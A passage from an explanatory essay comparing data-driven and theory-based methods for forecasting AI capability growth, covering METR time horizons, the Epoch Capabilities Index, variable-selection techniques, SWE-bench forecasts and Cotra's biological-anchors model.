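# Data-Driven and Theory-Based Models for Forecasting AI Capability Growth

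## What is forecast, and which variables are on offer

Forecasting AI capability growth means estimating how well future AI systems will perform, and by when. Most published forecasts start from past models' test scores, their release dates, and what outsiders know about how developers built them. The forecaster fits a line or a set of equations to this data and extrapolates. Two research organisations supply much of the data. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, and Epoch AI collects benchmark results and statistics on computing power. Both focus on frontier models, meaning models that perform at least as well as the best earlier models.

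Forecasters disagree about which variables to include in their equations. Some choose them based on past data, and often end up with only an AI model's release date. Others start with a theory of what drives progress, usually computing power, better algorithms and research effort, and build their equations from that.

### Four ways to put a number on capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Benchmark scores are easy to collect but hard to use for long-term trends, because they stop at 100%. When models get close to that limit, someone writes a harder test, and its scores can't be compared with the old ones. In 2025, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the models of 2027, since nobody had yet written tests hard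 enough for them. Scores also fail to separate models at the low end, where two early models of very different ability will both score 0% on research-level maths problems.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, have no ceiling. In the usual AI version, people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The ratings are fitted to these votes so that model A is expected to beat model B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and it measures what voters like, which may not be what a forecaster cares about.

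The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a similar idea to benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assume that

score(m, b) = sigmoid(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from near zero to near 100% as capability increases. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and keeping only models with results on more than three benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if other models' results link their benchmarks.

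The scale is arbitrary because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. The researchers therefore fixed the WinoGrande benchmark at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. The fit used neither dates nor computing power, so the roughly linear trend over time was not built in.

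Epoch rescales the published index to make the numbers easier to read. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Lee also computes the index separately by subject, which shows changes in ranking that the overall score hides. Astra leads in maths with 170 but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index by November 2026. Hong tried them and four others on real work tasks at Epoch, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

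METR's time horizon has drawn more attention than any other measure, largely because anyone can understand its units. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

To estimate it, METR first pays professionals to attempt each task against the clock and averages their successful times (a geometric mean). The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that for 29% of the tasks METR had to fall back on an expert's figure. METR then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

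p = sigmoid(b(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's horizon. The slope b determines how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and p is one half, which matches the definition of the horizon.

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and b = 0.6, using natural logarithms, completes 30-minute tasks about 70% of the time and eight-hour tasks about 30% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is about 12 minutes. A steeper slope would bring the two horizons closer together.

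The horizon h measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

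GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on reporting by The Information, the update includes longer tasks, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, and finds that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

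Individual time horizons have considerable measurement error, but ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. A doubling does not always represent the same increase in task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems, compared that with how long it takes people, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

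The ECI and the time horizon are correlated closely enough that forecasters convert one into the other. Ho and colleagues found h = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where h is the horizon in minutes and C is the ECI on their original scale. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizons (R² = 0.85). It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 180 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's figure of 137 minutes for GPT-5.

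Neither measure is the same as usefulness at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates suggest a 50% time horizon of under four hours on OpenAI's own research, while METR's tasks reportedly gave a horizon of a week in the same season. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the way success is judged both differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap as proof that the METR chart misleads. A milder reading is that time-horizon forecasts predict performance on tidy, automatically scored tasks, and that forecasting anything else requires a further step.

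### The candidate predictors

Six variables are commonly used to predict capability growth, and outsiders can observe some of them much more fully than others.

| Predictor | What it measures | What is public for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | The day the model became available | Everything |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training, in FLOP | A few developers' figures; otherwise outside estimates |
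| Algorithmic efficiency | Performance obtained per unit of training compute | Nothing direct; researchers infer it |
| Spending | Money for chips, data centres, salaries and training runs | Company totals at listed firms; seldom the cost of one model |
| Research staff | People, and increasingly AI agents, doing the research | Scattered headcounts and usage figures |
| Inference compute | Operations a model uses when it answers | Prices and reasoning settings; seldom the operations themselves |

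Release date is the only variable with no gaps. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases by four companies between 9 and 18 November, each with its exact date. But a capability exists before the model that has it goes on sale. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

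The training compute of a standard language model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (units of text) in the training data. In 2024 Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI withheld such details for GPT-4 in 2023, and the leading developers of closed models now usually do the same, so forecasters estimate compute for these models from chip counts and training times.

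Algorithmic efficiency is harder still, because nobody observes it directly. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that a base year's methods needed to reach the same performance, then efficiency A is 3 relative to that year, and a training run of C operations is worth 3C base-year operations. Forecasters call the product C × A effective compute. They usually estimate A from how much less compute newer models need to match older ones, so an error in the estimate of C also causes an error in A. Direct evidence from inside the companies would help. Zvi mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI recently disclosed how its models' pretraining perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same.

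Staff numbers used to be a reasonable proxy for research effort, but they are a worse one now that agents do part of the work. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. Forecasters who count only people will miss this, but to include agents they have to decide how much agent use, in dollars, is equivalent to one researcher.

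Developers hold much better data than they publish. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and concluded that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. A theory of progress needs findings like these, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot use the underlying numbers in their own models.

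Unlike the other variables, inference compute can be changed by the user after training. Many models have settings for how long they reason before answering, so a single model can have several scores. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a comparison in which OpenAI ran GPT-6.2 Astra at one reasoning setting and Claude Fable 5.2 at another, and claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points at about 5% of the cost per task. Plotting those two scores against release date leaves out inference compute, which differs a good deal between them.

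### Reduced-form and structural models

A reduced-form model is an equation fitted to an observed regularity, with no claim about what causes it. The smallest example uses only the date:

log h = a + b(date).

Here b is the yearly growth rate of the horizon, not the slope of the success curve, and the horizon doubles every (log 2)/b years. METR fits this equation to its frontier models, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites an R² of 0.98 for the fit.

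A structural model is a set of equations in which each stands for a causal mechanism, so that a forecaster can change one and leave the others alone. The smallest example makes the horizon depend on effective compute:

log h = k log(C × A),

plus a constant that depends on the units. The number k says how strongly the horizon responds. C and A then need equations of their own. Compute might follow from budgets and the price of chips, and efficiency from research effort.

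If compute and efficiency grow at steady exponential rates, g_C and g_A, the second model reduces to the first, with b = k(g_C + g_A). The two then give identical forecasts, and past data on horizons and dates cannot distinguish them. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of compute or efficiency changes. Suppose, for illustration, that compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency threefold, and the horizon eightfold, which is a doubling every four months. Then k is about 0.84. If compute growth drops to twofold a year, the structural model predicts a doubling every five and a half months. The date-only model keeps predicting a doubling every four months until there are enough new data to change the fit.

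That answer is useful only if two assumptions hold: k is correct and constant, and efficiency keeps growing at the same pace when compute growth slows.

### Three choices that people run together

A forecaster makes at least three decisions: which variables to use, what shape of curve to draw through them, and where to get the parameters. Arguments about "data-driven" and "theory-based" forecasts tend to treat these decisions as one.

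Ge and colleagues disagree with METR about the shape of the curve, but use the same single predictor, release date, and the same data on 15 frontier models. Instead of an exponential, they fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Its turning point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past when they wrote. The S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than the exponential, 27 against 340. As the researchers acknowledge, this comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR's line minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm. METR objects that data from the early part of an S-curve barely constrain its ceiling, so small changes in the data move the ceiling enormously. If the November figures are right, no levelling off has shown up so far.

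The same paper also changed the variables, adding a marker for whether developers had trained a model to reason step by step, and tried that version with three different curve shapes. So a forecaster can use theory to choose the variables and data to choose the curve, or the reverse. The parameters are a separate choice. A forecaster can estimate k from past horizons, take it from small-scale training experiments, or ask experts for it. A model with an elaborate causal structure and parameters fitted to a dozen points may depend more on the data than a straight line does.

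The dispute over the first of these choices is older than AI. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, of the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, published *Measuring Business Cycles*, which charted how many economic series rise and fall through booms and slumps. The economist Tjalling Koopmans attacked the book a year later in a review titled "Measurement Without Theory". He argued that nobody can measure everything, so the choice of series already relies on some theory, and readers can't criticise a theory that is left unstated. He added that regularities can't be used to predict the effects of a policy change without a theory of the behaviour behind them, a point that Robert Lucas sharpened in the 1970s. Rutledge Vining defended Burns and Mitchell's approach in 1949. He said that Koopmans's preferred theory, which started from the decisions of individual households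 and firms, was itself unproven, and that a young science has to explore its data to find hypotheses worth testing.

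## The case for letting the data choose the variables

Data-driven forecasters of AI still rely on something like Vining's argument for exploring the data first. Nobody has a proven theory of what makes AI models more capable, so on this view a forecaster should collect the available measurements and keep only those that have predicted well, which often leaves just the release date.

Release date has advantages as a predictor. Anyone can look it up for any public model, and it is the only candidate whose future values are certain. A forecaster who relies on training compute has to forecast compute first, and any error in the compute forecast carries over to the capability forecast. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared date with compute as predictors, then used date alone for their published forecasts because developers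 no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models.

A forecast that doesn't rely on a theory also avoids that theory's errors. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, equations that predict a language model's error from its size, training data and compute. The equations implied that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that training data should grow about as fast as model size. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the newer rule cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to four for the leading models of the time. A forecast built on the 2020 equations contained their mistake, unlike a trend line fitted to scores over time.

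The main argument for using release date is that it stands in for things outsiders can't measure. Over time, engineers find better training recipes, data get cleaner, and budgets rise, though developers may disclose none of it. Pimpale and colleagues concede that there is "no inherent reason" to think a release date influences performance, but they speculate that it is a good aggregate measure of better algorithms and growing compute, especially at the frontier. Release date works this way as long as compute and efficiency both grow at steady exponential rates.

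### From a list of candidates to a forecast

The forecaster begins with a list of candidate variables or equations and a loss function, usually squared error, which turns prediction errors into one number to minimise. The forecaster then uses a selection rule to choose from the list, refits the chosen model to all the data, and enters future values of its variables to get a forecast.

The selection rule is necessary because adding a variable never worsens a least-squares fit to past data. A model with as many variables as data points usually fits those points perfectly, but its forecasts are worthless.

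One common rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. For normally distributed errors, and leaving out a constant, it is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n.

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of constants to estimate. The forecaster picks the equation with the lowest BIC. Each extra variable adds ln n to the BIC, so it has to reduce the errors enough to offset that. With 200 data points, it has to cut the RSS by about 3%. With 15, the number of frontier models in the METR data that Ge and colleagues used, it has to cut the RSS by about 17%.

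This largely explains why forecasters so often end up with date as their only variable. Date already accounts for about 98% of the variation in those models' log horizons. Because compute rises with date, adding it explains little more, and BIC could reject it even if compute were the real driver. A useless variable would pass the same test by chance about one time in seven.

Cross-validation measures prediction errors directly. In the leave-one-out version, the forecaster removes one data point, fits the equation to the rest, predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point:

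CV = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ)².

Here yᵢ is the actual value and ŷ₋ᵢ is the prediction from the equation fitted without it. The rule favours equations that predict left-out values well over those that only fit the data used to estimate them. It is not quite a test of forecasting, because data from 2023 models can help to "predict" a model from 2015.

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, estimates the coefficients and selects the variables in one go. It minimises

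(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − a − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|,

where xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j for data point i, bⱼ is its coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only predictor, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, has a least-squares coefficient of 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the lasso shrinks this to 0.8. If the least-squares coefficient is only 0.08, the lasso sets it to exactly zero and the variable drops out. The ridge or L2 penalty uses squared coefficients instead. It would shrink 0.08 to about 0.07 and keep the variable. Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation.

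### What ninety versions of one equation could settle

Ho and colleagues combined cross-validation with a lasso-type penalty to answer a question about the past: how fast did training methods for language models improve between 2012 and 2023? They started from DeepMind's scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is a model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the researchers generally set it to zero because their data barely constrained it. They then treated newer models as if they were larger and had more data:

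N_eff = N exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D exp(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of algorithmic progress. So even in an equation taken from theory, the variable that stands for better algorithms is the calendar.

The researchers wrote 15 versions of this equation and tried each with six penalty strengths, for a total of 90 specifications. They compared the specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation on published language models, and added a few more versions as checks. The table gives the lowest error for each of some of the versions.

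| Version of the equation | Mean squared error on held-out models |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve the use of both parameters and data (chosen) | 0.04856 |
| Algorithms improve only the use of data | 0.04870 |
| Algorithms improve only the use of parameters | 0.04925 |
| Transformers scale at a different rate from other designs | 0.05005 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.06310 |
| Total compute replaces parameters and data | 0.72048 |

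Adding the date terms cut the error by 23%, which is good evidence that something besides size and data was improving. The results could not show whether it was better use of parameters or better use of data, because the versions that include only one of these predict almost equally well.

The final choice also involved judgment. A version with a separate rate of progress for each benchmark scored 0.04848, slightly better than the one the researchers chose. They preferred the simpler equation because it performed essentially as well and gave a single rate of progress. Under that equation, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best specifications gave 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so relying on one equation had understated the uncertainty.

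The data seem to count against the compute-only version, a plausible theory, but part of its failure may come from the fitting procedure. Ho and colleagues explain the failure by pointing out that this version treats a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as equal to a model with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. That is a real defect, but the R² of 0.91 they report for their chosen equation implies that always guessing the average would give an error of roughly 0.54. An equation with its own constants should do at least that well.

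Later work changed the explanation for algorithmic progress more than the estimated rate. The 2025 paper on the ECI estimated the rate again from benchmark scores and got higher figures that were broadly consistent with earlier ones. Experiments posed a bigger challenge. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated their rate to a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2014 and 2023, while cautioning that nothing in their data directly showed a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations at small scale and, even with estimates from other studies added, could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They concluded that most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. The experiments revealed this growing advantage, which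 the data on published models had been too limited to show. Cross-validation had ranked an equation that included it slightly below the winner.

### One number from many benchmarks

Dozens of benchmarks exist, and a forecaster who wants to predict one of them could use any of the others as predictors. Latent factor methods avoid that choice by compressing all the scores into one or a few numbers. The most common is principal component analysis. It gives each model m a weighted sum of its benchmark scores,

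S_m = w₁B₁,m + w₂B₂,m + … + w_T B_T,m,

and finds the weights that make S vary as much as possible across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. Further components capture what is left over.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 open models from 21 families, which are sets of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. The researchers interpreted the first component as general capability because it weights all the benchmarks.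 The second gives more weight to maths and coding, and the third mainly weights programming.

They built what they call an observational scaling law on these components. With PC-1 alone, it amounts to two equations:

S_m = θ_f log C_m + ν_f and E_m = sigmoid(βS_m + α).

C_m is training compute, and E_m is the model's error rate on a harder task. The constants α and β are the same for every family, but θ_f and ν_f differ because some recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. Within each family, PC-1 rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

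Ordinary scaling laws require someone to train a series of models, often only three to five, whereas this method uses models that other people have already trained. It also works for models whose compute is secret, since S_m comes from public scores. Ruan and colleagues report that data from models weaker than GPT-3.5 was enough to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent.

PC-1 has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. Unlike the ECI, it is a plain weighted sum of scores, so it stops rising when its benchmarks saturate. It also gives no dates. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the observational method needs benchmark results from a new model family before it can predict anything about that family. To forecast the capabilities of models that don't exist yet, forecasters have to predict PC-1 from something else.

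Kearns (2026) also questions what PC-1 measures, arguing in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it is largely a proxy for model size. His alternative treats size as an input to several capabilities, and benchmark scores as imperfect measurements of those capabilities. On a large public leaderboard, his model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the observational method. A data-driven forecaster could reply that a proxy for size is very useful when developers keep size secret. Still, Kearns's result suggests that a little theory can improve prediction, at least for open models whose size is public.

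### Six pathways and 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues used two inputs to predict benchmark scores: release date and training compute. They adjusted compute for the common practice of training small models on more data than is efficient, which makes the models cheaper to run. Each input could predict scores directly, through PC-1, or through the model's Elo rating on the voting site Chatbot Arena, for a total of six pathways.

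A direct pathway fits an S-curve from the input to the benchmark score, using only frontier models. An indirect pathway first fits a straight line from the input to Elo or PC-1, also using only frontier models, and then fits an S-curve from Elo or PC-1 to the benchmark score, using all models.

The data covered 38 models with both Elo ratings and results on six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning, maths and expert knowledge. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each pathway on the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and predicted the one after, repeating this until they had three tests. When a pathway used PC-1, they calculated it without the benchmark they were predicting.

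Before testing the full pathways, they checked how well each variable predicts scores across all the models when its true value is known. The typical error (RMSE) was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for date. Scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.068 is about 7 percentage points. This comparison unfairly favors PC-1 and Elo, because nobody knows either before a model exists.

The full pathways start from compute or date alone, and the researchers scored them only on frontier models:

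| Stepping stone | RMSE from compute | RMSE from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was clearly a worse predictor than compute across all models, but the best two pathways at the frontier both start from date. The main reason is that developers release models of very different sizes at the same time. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on a single day. Forecasts based on date give all three the same score, while forecasts based on compute give them different scores. Frontier models tend to be large for their time and to use recent methods, so their release dates reflect both compute and algorithms. Compute doesn't measure improvements in algorithms, so a line fitted to the compute and scores of older models will tend to underestimate newer ones.

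That can't be the whole explanation, because compute still predicted frontier models' scores slightly better than date did when each was used directly. Date did better only when the forecast went through an intermediate measure. A plausible reason is that an S-curve fitted to a few early frontier models is unstable when extended into the future. With an intermediate measure, the S-curve can be fitted to all the available models, and only a straight line has to be fitted against date.

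The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because each test period contains few frontier models, some periods lasted only about two months, and the frontier by date may not contain the same models as the frontier by compute. A good fit to past data also did not show which pathway would forecast best. All four straight lines from an input to a stepping stone had an R² of at least 0.91 over the whole data set, including the line from compute to Elo, which is part of the worst pathway in the table.

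### The forecasts of 54% and 87%

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which predicts Elo ratings from release dates and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They chose it because nearly every public frontier model has an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. Their best-known forecast is for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects. To solve each one, an AI system has to write a code change that passes tests it cannot see.

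Results on it depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026: 54% for a simple scaffold and 87% for the best available. (Their list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.)

The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025 according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a There's AI For That leaderboard based on developers' own figures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also lists 80.9% as the state of the art in February. The forecast of 87% was therefore about six points too high, which is less than the pathway's typical error of 9.5 points in the backtests. On the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 passed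 87% in mid-April, three months later than forecast.

The forecast of 54% looks much too low. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, which use a minimal scaffold with only a command line, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. All three models came out before January 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because Pimpale and colleagues cut each attempt off at 50 messages or 2 million tokens, whereas GPT-5.2 used an average of 2.09 million tokens per problem in the Vals AI runs. Such limits can affect scores a good deal. When Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page rates the benchmark "Flawed", upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly.

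Even so, the forecasts implied a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds, and the actual gap was about 5 points. The models had probably learned to do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to do for them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the new reasoning models.

The six-point miss may be due partly to flaws in the benchmark rather than in the method. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate would put the limit higher.

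Scores passed 84% anyway, and by September 2026 Vals AI had reported 97% for Claude Opus 5. Memorization may explain part of this. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. Nobody has measured how much the flawed tests lowered scores or how much the leaked answers raised them. The forecast of 87% therefore predicted the published scores reasonably well, but it is hard to say how well it predicted coding ability.

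### When more variables make forecasts worse

Supporters of short equations can point to a much larger test from outside AI. For *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), M'Hamdi and Jeong collected 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They followed 204 capabilities, such as memory clock speed, and defined the frontier for each as roughly the top 1% of products to date. They tried to predict whether a frontier would jump by more than about 26% in a given year.

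The basic model used four variables that describe the frontier's past, such as its recent growth and the time since its last jump. A larger model added twenty more, covering competition between manufacturers, the number and mix of products, and progress on related components. For each year from 2005 to 2023, the researchers fitted both models only to data from earlier years and compared their predictions.

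The twenty extra variables made the forecasts worse. The comparison used the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with a jump than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The extra variables lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074), and it fell in 15 of the 19 years. The average loss remained when the researchers left out the two worst years, and when they switched to a more flexible machine-learning method. The larger model was also badly overconfident. When it gave a 30 to 40% chance of a jump, jumps happened 10% of the time.

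M'Hamdi and Jeong had 2,393 test cases with 262 jumps, and adding twenty plausible variables still made predictions worse. That is a useful warning for AI forecasters, who have far less data. But we can learn little from this result about the variables that matter most in the AI debate, because the added variables described the market for components. They did not include research spending or any other input comparable to training compute, and the researchers say their result doesn't rule out useful information in demand or prices.

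The study also had a different target, component frontiers, which mostly move in isolated jumps. Predicting the year of a jump is harder than extending a fairly smooth trend like the ECI's. The study did not test variable selection, because its main models used a fixed-strength ridge penalty, which keeps every variable. A lasso might have dropped most of the twenty variables without reducing accuracy. The study's forecasts got worse when variables were added without selecting among them, which supports the data-driven procedure but not release date in particular.

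### Prediction without causes

The standard objection is that a variable can predict well without causing anything. For example, a model's release date can help predict its capability but doesn't cause it. The problem is subtler in Ho and colleagues' cross-validation, where equations with different accounts of what algorithms improve had nearly the same error. Treating the equation with the lowest error as an explanation would mean relying on a difference in the fourth decimal place.

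Supporters of this approach reply that many decisions don't need an explanation. In 2015, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues illustrated this by comparing someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, who needs to know whether dancing causes rain, with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs to know only how likely rain is. A good forecast is enough for the second decision, provided that whatever made it reliable in the past still holds.

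A government office that wants a new cybersecurity test ready before models can pass the old one needs to know when that will happen, and a trend line may be the best source available. But a government considering a cap on training compute needs to know what the cap would change, and a trend line based only on release dates gives the same forecast with or without the cap.

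## The case for models built from theory

A forecaster can use a structural model to estimate the effects of a cap on training compute by slowing compute growth in the model and recalculating the forecast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did this with OpenAI's compute projections in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), assuming that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute.

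A bigger advantage of theory is that it can cover events with no precedent. If AI systems take over most AI research, the pace of progress will depend partly on how good those systems already are, and there are no past data from such a period. A structural forecaster can still combine separate observations, such as how much research it took to double efficiency in the past and how the share of automated tasks rises as models improve. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, without faster compute growth to explain it. That fits a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, but it would also fit a one-off advance in training methods, and a model based only on dates gives no reason to expect either.

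Structural models also address Koopmans's complaint that readers can't criticise an unstated theory. Forecasters write down their equations and the numbers they guessed, so a critic can rerun the model with different numbers.

### When compute becomes sufficient

The simplest of these models look for the year when somebody can afford enough compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on "biological anchors". She wanted to date transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her condition amounts to

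I × F × A ≥ T.

I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Their product is effective compute. T is the effective compute needed to train a transformative system. I, F and A each grow over time, and the forecast is the first year their product reaches T.

Nobody knows T, so Cotra took reference points from biology. A common estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations per second, and a 32-year-old has lived about a billion seconds. Learning over that time therefore takes about 10^24 operations, before any adjustment for how inefficiently machines learn. At the high end, she estimated that all nervous systems over evolution performed about 10^41 operations.

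Most of her weight went to anchors between these two, which assume a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain. For those,

T = (operations per second of experience) × (seconds of experience per data point) × (number of data points).

The number of data points grows with the size of the network. Cotra's "horizon length" is the amount of experience needed to judge whether the system is performing well, which could be a second for predicting text and far longer for running a company. It is unrelated to METR's time horizon. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and got a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

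The anchors, which range from a lifetime to evolution, differ by a factor of 10^17. Because effective compute grows exponentially, large errors in the compute requirement T become much smaller errors in the date. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a requirement ten times too high delays the forecast by only one year, and crossing the whole range takes 17 years. At threefold growth, it takes about 36. A sceptic can still object that we may learn little from a brain about what a very different machine needs.

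### Getting the requirement from scaling laws

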